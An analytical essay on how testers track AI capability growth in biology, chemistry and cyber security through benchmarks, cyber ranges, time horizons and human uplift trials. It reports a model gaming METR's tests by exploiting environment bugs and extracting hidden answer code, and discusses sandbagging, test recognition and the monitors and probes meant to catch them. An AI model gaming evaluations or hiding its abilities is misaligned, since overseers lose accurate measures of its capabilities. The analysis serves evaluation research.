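*Interpreting ECI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that most public multiple-choice tests relevant to biological risk had saturated by June 2025. The main exception was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

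A saturated test may still contain some useful questions. In a RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. Many tasks no longer provided information about the leading models, but a set of difficult ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in these difficult tasks, which the researchers thought were the most relevant to real risks. Averaging over all the tasks makes such gains look smaller. Suppose every model solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and a new model solves 12 of the 20 hard ones where an older model solved 4. The average score rises only from 84% to 92%, although the score on the hard tasks has tripled.

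Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions or answers in training, and it can raise scores long before a test would otherwise saturate. Any public question may end up in the next model's training data. FUSE's knowledge test draws on public question sets, and Jin and colleagues did not check whether the models had already seen them. Some of the rise in knowledge scores they recorded across releases could therefore be memorisation.

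Private questions are safer, and AISI has developed two sets of its own, in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors, so they have to trust the tester's account of what the scores measure.

### Combined indices

Since individual tests saturate so quickly, some groups combine many of them into one long series. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the basic method, which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a question:

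score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method links benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder. Researchers can then compare an old model tested only on easy benchmarks with a new one tested only on hard ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

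As with θ, the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them by using one benchmark, WinoGrande, as the reference point. GPT-5's score of 2.65 on this scale means little without a comparison, such as GPT-4's score of 1.60.

The Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio publishes on a public dashboard, applies the same method to biology. It is better than Epoch AI's index for tracking biological risk. SecureBio runs each test with identical configurations for all models. Some of Epoch AI's data comes from outside sources, which often used a different scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) for each model. Ho and colleagues also acknowledged that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

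Any single number loses information about what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Scores in hazardous subjects can also diverge. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, the ability scores that Jin and colleagues calculated fell from 0.77 to −0.37 in biology and rose from −0.11 to 1.11 in chemistry. The average of the two hardly moved, from 0.33 to 0.37, so a reader who had only the average would miss both changes. A filter may have caused some of the fall in biology.

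An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Because the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions, splitting a benchmark in half roughly doubles its weight. Errors in a benchmark's answers carry over into the index. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had yet done well on them. A rising index is therefore good evidence that models are improving in general, but much weaker evidence about any one hazard.

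### Better models or better testing

Testers get better over time at elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. When scores rise from one release to the next, part of the rise may come from better elicitation rather than a more capable model.

AISI measured how large this effect can be on SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. At each date it compared the strongest model in a simple scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outside developers had built. The difference peaked in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in the simple scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. A tester who switched from the simple scaffold to the best one at that point would have recorded more than a generation of progress from the same model.

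The gap has narrowed since then. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether the benchmark is close to saturation, or whether developers haven't built good scaffolds for the newest models yet.

Scaffolds also matter in cyber security. AISI's researchers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for a single model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model could also reach a 25% success rate using about 13% of the text it needed with the ordinary one. Before crediting the model for a ten-point difference between two releases on a test like this, a reader should check whether the testers changed the scaffold.

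The simplest way to compare scores from different dates is to run the old model again with the new tools. Suppose the old model scored 30% with the old tools and the new model scores 55% with the new ones. If the old model now scores 40% with the new tools, the tools account for 10 points of the rise and the new model for the other 15. This works only while the old model is available, which is a good reason for developers to keep old versions accessible to testers.

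Always testing with the same tools would isolate changes in the model, but the scores would increasingly understate what a capable user could do. Testing with the best tools available at each date gives more information about risk. Ideally testers would publish both sets of scores. Even then, the scores may understate the most a model can do. AISI acknowledges this about its own results, because it often can't train the models further and doesn't give them as much computing time as they could use.

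For an open-weight model, a developer can estimate the maximum more directly by doing what a well-resourced attacker might do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released its gpt-oss models. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger model to stop refusing, and then to do as well as possible in biology and in cyber security.

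On one open-ended biology test, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training the model exceeded the expert baseline. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On most tests it also did worse than a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In outside tests that OpenAI commissioned from SecureBio, the retrained model scored roughly level with o3 and three to five points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

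OpenAI used these results in its decision to release gpt-oss, partly because the model seemed to add little to what open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. The "worst case" is also only the worst that one team could achieve with 2025 methods. Someone with better data or techniques might elicit greater capabilities from the same parameters.

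Repeating the exercise for each release would produce a series of estimated maximums that refusals could not distort. But if the training methods improved between releases, testers would again need to apply the new methods to an old model to tell how much of the rise came from the new model.

### When a model recognises a test

Testers usually assume that a model tries equally hard in every test. A model that recognises a test might behave differently than in ordinary use, for example by refusing more requests. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

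A bias that stayed the same from release to release would distort each score but have less effect on the trend. The greater danger is that newer models deliberately fail tasks more often than older ones. Suppose an old model can solve 40% of a set of tasks and solves all of those in the test. Its successor can solve 60% but deliberately fails a third of those. Both score 40%, so the testers miss a large increase in a dangerous capability.

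AISI found that some models could underperform on dangerous tasks when researchers told them to, and that even open-weight models several generations behind the leaders could do so subtly. This matters for a series of scores only if models do it without instructions. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming. In a few cases, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently.

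Zero cases in 2,700 transcripts would mean, with 95% confidence, that models reason openly about sandbagging in fewer than about one transcript in 900, if the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were representative. Neither condition is certain, and AISI accepts that its monitor might miss a model that underperforms without writing down its intention. The results cover models released up to October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Models seem to have recognised tests more often than they sandbagged in those transcripts, but "a few cases" is too vague to compare with a later count.

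Detecting deliberate underperformance may also become harder. AISI tested monitors that read a model's output and probes that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. With small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model on a complex task involving tools, both became less accurate. This is probably partly because models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, which are easy to mistake for deliberate ones. Further training that rewards correct answers, as in the gpt-oss study, might recover some of the hidden ability, but testers who only have access to the developer's ordinary interface usually can't train the model this way.

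## What repeated tests have recorded since 2022

AISI and SecureBio each give successive models the same questions, and both have published the resulting series of scores. AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, including some released in 2022. SecureBio's dashboard covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures.

System cards are harder to read this way because their tests change. Turner found other new tests besides Bio-Probe in the GPT-6.2 card, including EUREKA-Bench, which tests whether a model can devise new methods in computational biology, and a simulation by the firm Sequitur Research of several weeks of laboratory work. Without scores for older models, the results of such tests can't show how capabilities have changed between releases.

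In an exercise described in the same card, two pandemic scientists tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They judged the model weak at combining known concepts into novel scenarios. This is a useful check on high scores in question-and-answer tests, but someone would need to repeat the exercise with another model to learn whether the weakness is shrinking.

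### Biology and chemistry

AISI's private question sets cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general scientific knowledge. PhD-level experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and AISI reports each model's score relative to those baselines. In 2022, models scored 40% below the biology experts' score, or about 23%. A model first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025, the best model scored 60% above them, or about 61%. Chemistry scores lagged but were rising quickly.

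On the troubleshooting questions within these sets, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did. The best model scored about 83% in biology, almost 90% higher than the experts. A perfect score would be only 2.3 times the biology experts' score, so results on these questions will soon level off even if models keep improving.

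AISI also has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. An automated judge scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. Models took longer to succeed on questions that include photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on three sets of these questions, and models first beat them in mid-2025. Models in 2025 could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to design the plasmid from start to finish.

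AISI's charts show the best score so far at each date, so the lines never fall. They are a fair guide to what the strongest available model could do, but they can't show whether a new model got worse at something, which has happened repeatedly in SecureBio's tests.

An earlier study shows that measured progress depends heavily on the choice of test. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) covers 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, each run ten times on eight biology benchmarks. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, the best score more than quadrupled over the period, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. On several older benchmarks, including the biology questions in WMDP, scores levelled off well below 100%, which Justen attributed to saturation and to errors in the benchmarks themselves.

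### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, many of them about experiments that went wrong. The model has to select every correct answer from a list, so guesses are rarely right. SecureBio still uses the test, and the leading models still get different scores on it.

| Date | Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Expert virologists | about 22% |
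| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 58% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% |

The best OpenAI score rose by about 8 points in the year after o3 and by about 9 points in the next seven months. Four models are too few to establish that this apparent acceleration is real. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra is also corrected for refusals, and a refusal rate of only 5% would make it uncertain by more than its three-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 refused nothing, so its score doesn't have this uncertainty.

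SecureBio gives the GPT-5.5 score a margin of 0.3 points either way. With 322 questions, a margin that small can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The model would score nearly the same on a retest, but its score could easily differ by several points on a new set of 322 virology questions.

GPT-5.5 also outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before in SecureBio's testing. Once a model outscores every expert, its rank against individual virologists can't improve, but its score on the questions still can. GPT-6.2 Astra again scored about 61% on a newer version of the test, which SecureBio built to be harder to pass by shortcuts. This makes it less likely that the model relied on clues in the original test's wording.

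In SecureBio's other tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did modestly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about especially dangerous human pathogens, but worse on general molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. It also scored slightly lower, 69.8% against GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%, on a test of whether an agent can get sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. SecureBio concluded that the release brought mixed changes in biology and no distinct step change.

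Earlier results on World-Class Biology were uneven. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in April 2026, while the older GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 56.2% and 57.2% on the questions they answered. But the older models refused about 16% of the questions, so these scores don't show which model had more knowledge of biology.

### How testers estimate a time horizon

AISI sorts cyber security tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025, the best models completed half of them, and one had completed a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. But success rates at several levels of difficulty don't provide a single measure of progress.

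AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR developed the method for software tasks. It has five steps:

1. Testers collect tasks of very different lengths and establish how long each takes a skilled person. AISI timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
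2. They run the model on every task, usually several times, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. They fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve passes through the chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
5. They repeat this for the leading model at each date and fit an exponential trend to the horizons. The doubling time is how long the trend takes to double.

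The curve in the third step has the same shape as the item response formula without guessing, with task length in place of question difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count the same as the step from one hour to two. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and β = 0.7, the formula gives these success rates:

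| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so comparing one laboratory's 50% figure with another's 80% figure would be misleading. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a one-hour horizon might take two minutes to finish a task that takes a human an hour.

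Fitting a time horizon requires some tasks that the model fails. If it solves even the longest tasks every time, the data don't show where its success rate would start to fall, and a horizon of 20 hours fits about as well as one of 2,000.

### How fast cyber horizons have grown

AISI's first published series runs from early 2023 to mid-2025. Over that period, the length of cyber tasks that models could handle at a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes to over an hour. A rise from ten minutes to an hour would be about 2.6 doublings, or one about every 11 months. The real doubling time must have been shorter, because the first figure was below ten minutes and the last was above an hour. AISI estimated it at about eight months and described that as an upper bound.

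In February 2026 AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At a doubling time of eight months, horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at 4.7 months they grow almost sixfold. The new estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared, so slower growth in earlier years no longer lengthens it. The estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

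Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The longest task would take a human expert 12 hours. Both models were at the limit of what the test can measure, and AISI could not tell whether the results marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

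AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task so that it can compare results over time. The tests would have reached their ceiling sooner without this cap, as success rates in uncapped runs were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the capped results probably understate how much they have improved.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, has a separate cyber series that also uses METR's method, with working times from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the series shows a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Two teams using different tasks have found a faster pace in recent years, so the speed-up is less likely to come from one team's choice of tasks. A flaw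 in METR's method could still affect both results.

### The newest cyber results

Later evidence comes from harder tests, most of which have only a short history. The firm Irregular gave the same sets of challenges to GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, and to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including recovery from its own mistakes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

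| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These are large gains within a few months. The difficulty labels may not be fully reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the test can still measure further progress.

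Models have completed AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, much sooner than the designers expected. In "The Last Ones", models must complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI recorded an average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 and also finished a second range that no model had solved before, so part of the progress occurred between checkpoints of the same named model.

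AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had done so with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

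Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 78% on this range. But a jump from total failure to total success doesn't require an equally large jump in skill. In an attack that needs 30 steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 4% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 74%. Counts of completed steps, like those for "The Last Ones", show gradual improvement better than pass-or-fail results do.

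A setup error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. The models could reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: the network was small, one of Windows' main security features was off, and no human defenders were watching. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for what the models can do in this simulated network, since better tools or larger budgets might help them further, but it would be wrong to treat the results as a minimum for how they would do against a company whose security team is looking for them.

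### How the scoring of cheating can decide a result

METR (2026) met a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR worked out the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

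| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly 4.6 doublings. AISI calculates a doubling time of about four months from METR's series. At that rate, the choice of rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

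The rule matters so much because METR's suite has few long tasks, and those tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR's standard rule is the least likely to overstate ability, but if newer models cheat more, applying it to every model makes progress look slower than it is. Fixing the bugs and rerunning both old and new models would be better.

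METR has since moved towards other kinds of test. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

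### Comparing the domains

A doubling time of 4.7 months in cyber security and a gain of 9 points in virology are in different units, because a time horizon can keep doubling while a test score can't go above 100%. The doubling time doesn't necessarily mean faster progress in cyber security. A fairer comparison uses the same two models in both domains.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks apart. In biology, the newer model scored about three points higher on the virology test but lower on others. In cyber security, both models solved the Zero Energy range, but the median run time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost from $429 to $168. This is only one pair of models from one company, and speed on a single range is a narrow measure. Still, the results fit the longer series, in which biology performance has improved fairly steadily and progress in cyber security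 may be speeding up.

There is less data on chemistry, because AISI's published series covers only models released up to October 2025 and SecureBio tests only biology. Models' software skills improved sharply over the same years. On AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, their success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025, but they still struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

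One possible reason for the difference is that a computer can check whether a break-in or a program worked, so developers can train models on large numbers of such tasks. A laboratory result takes days and is harder to score. METR's November results are consistent with this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes exponential gains where software can check the answer and weaker results where the task needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

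Automatic scoring may make the cyber results overstate how well models do real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests scored this way favour tidy tasks, and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter time horizons. His argument is stronger for research, where people often disagree about what counts as success, than for cyber attack, where an intruder either gains control of a system or doesn't. But real networks contain old equipment, ordinary users and defenders who react, all of which AISI's published ranges have so far left out.

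## From test scores to what people can do with a model

GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on virology questions where expert virologists average about 22%, but that comparison doesn't measure what a person could do with the model. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, the gain in what people achieve with a model relative to "a status quo" (RAND-led paper, abstract reproduced by Signature Science, 2026).

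Researchers have to choose a baseline against which to measure how much a model helps people. Most give the comparison group the internet without AI, which now means blocking the AI summaries in search results. Someone who can already use last year's model, or ask a friend who works in a laboratory, would gain less from a new model than such a study suggests.

Researchers also choose how to express the gain. If 5% of people succeed with the internet and 10% with a model, the uplift is 5 percentage points, a ratio of 2, or an odds ratio of 2.1. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The ratio and the odds ratio are close only when success is rare. Going from 50% to 82.5% multiplies the success rate by 1.65 and the odds by 4.7.

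### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of uplift, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off, so filters are unlikely to have reduced the measured benefit much.

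Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could not ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. To complete the core sequence of tasks, participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in completions to more than a doubling.

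The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is much better evidence against the large effect people expected, since a 27% completion rate would have meant about 21 completions in the model group instead of four.

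The model group showed some signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. Across the four main tasks, more of the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is a reasonable best guess, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval is consistent with no benefit.

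### Why expert-level answers helped so little

Improving at one step of a long procedure does little to help people complete it if they still fail at the other steps. In the trial, models raised the success rate in cell culture by a factor of about 1.25. If success on the other steps had stayed the same, that would have raised completion of the core sequence from 6.6% to about 8.2%, a change far too small to detect in a trial of 153 people.

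A test question also makes the model's task easier, because an expert has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A novice has to do all of this alone and then judge whether the answer is right. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, who recalled answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". In the model group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, which left some of the models' abilities unused. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

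Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice was a large part of the problem, not just a lack of practical skill. They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right fragments before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

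Counting only the participants who chose the correct fragments raises the apparent success rate of the practical work from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). The higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, choosing fragments is done on a computer, and newer models can improve at it even if people's laboratory skills stay the same. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so they expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

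Better tests of planning can check part of that prediction. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to test whether models can plan this kind of DNA assembly. But the simulator can't reproduce all the variation in materials and handling, and the test doesn't measure whether a model improves anyone's results in the lab.

It is also unclear whether heavier use of a model improves results. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better in cell culture, but AISI reported that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with the model. In both cases, participants chose how much to use the model. Keen participants may have asked more questions and also worked harder, while struggling ones may have asked more because they were stuck.

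### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet. Participants could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

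People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. Almost 90% of the people with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

A critical review, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the accuracy behind the multiplier at 5% without models and 17% with them, so people with models still got most answers wrong. The results on written questions also depend on only ten people, and some participants had experience testing or prompting models, which most novices lack. But for one virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model.

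Most of these novices would have done better by trusting the model more. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, according to the Hindustan Times, while o3 alone scores 43.8%, so a person who submitted o3's answers unchanged would have beaten the average participant.

When AISI had non-experts write virus-recovery protocols, models raised their odds of success 4.7-fold compared with the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). That would mean a success rate of about 34% with a model if 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, or about 82% if half did.

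Some of the gap between these results and those of the laboratory trial exists because the teams expressed uplift differently. The table puts the results on the same scale, with odds ratios for the first two studies calculated from their reported success rates.

| Study | What participants did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the core laboratory sequence | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Grew cells in the laboratory | 1.8 |
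| Zhang and colleagues | Did biology tasks on a computer | 3.9 |
| AISI | Wrote a feasible protocol | 4.7 |

Gains on tasks done at a computer are still larger, most likely because the model can produce the finished product. A participant who has to write a protocol can hand in what the model wrote, but one who has to grow cells must carry out the model's advice in the laboratory, where the work can fail in many other ways. The studies also used different people and standards of success, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from laboratory work.

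### Epoch AI's criticism of developers' tests

These human studies bear on a dispute that began before their results were out. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had this capability, but had not shown that it did. That June, Ho and Berg asked in a piece for Epoch AI whether developers' tests justified such decisions.

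They had three complaints. The first was that developers relied heavily on automatically marked questions, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These questions saturated quickly, and some had little to do with an attack. In one set, models had to find errors that the question writers had inserted into public protocols, although an attacker could just look up the correct version.

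Developers also published too little about their other tests for outsiders to interpret the results. In one of Anthropic's trials, the internet group scored 25% and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift, which implies a score of 125%. The company did not explain what range of scores was possible. Ho and Berg accepted that publishing some details could help attackers, but the range of possible scores is unlikely to do so. They also pointed out that companies have an incentive to test too little, and that readers could rarely compare models from different companies.

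Their last complaint was that the written tests did not address the objections of the people most sceptical of the risk, because the tests measured neither physical skill nor access to a laboratory. Sceptics argue that attackers need both, that the skill comes from practice, and that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. They noted that expert virologists don't single out physical skill as the main obstacle, and that many people already have access to laboratories. Developers' tests covered much of the path to a weapon, and models no longer failed them. The sceptics wanted evidence that would be slow and expensive to produce, and a company has to decide about safeguards before that evidence exists.

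The disagreement is mostly about what to do while the evidence is missing. A sceptic wants proof of danger before a company restricts a useful product, while Ho and Berg thought it was enough that the company could not rule the danger out. The second position is more convincing when the possible harm is a pandemic and the company can relax its safeguards later.

The laboratory trial, in which Claude Opus 4 was one of the available models, later gave the sceptics some support. It suggests that the immediate risk from novices was lower than the question-and-answer scores implied. It doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because the confidence interval is wide and Anthropic could not have known the result at the time. The trial also doesn't address the objection about laboratories, since the organisers gave participants a laboratory.

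### Why the studies do not form a series

None of these studies can show whether uplift is rising, because they differ in their tasks and participants, and all three used models from 2025 or earlier. The models also changed during the laboratory trial, when participants received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks, so they don't provide a useful baseline.

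The results also arrive late. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier models that companies launched during the trial. Active Site, the non-profit behind the trial, planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, but does not appear to have done so by early December. No other published 2026 trial seems to repeat an earlier design.

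A repeat would need many more people to detect a moderate effect. Let a be the completion rate without a model, b the rate with one, and m their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about n people:

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² / (b − a)²

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With a = 5%, the required group size depends heavily on how large the uplift is:

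| Completion with a model | People per group |
|---|---|
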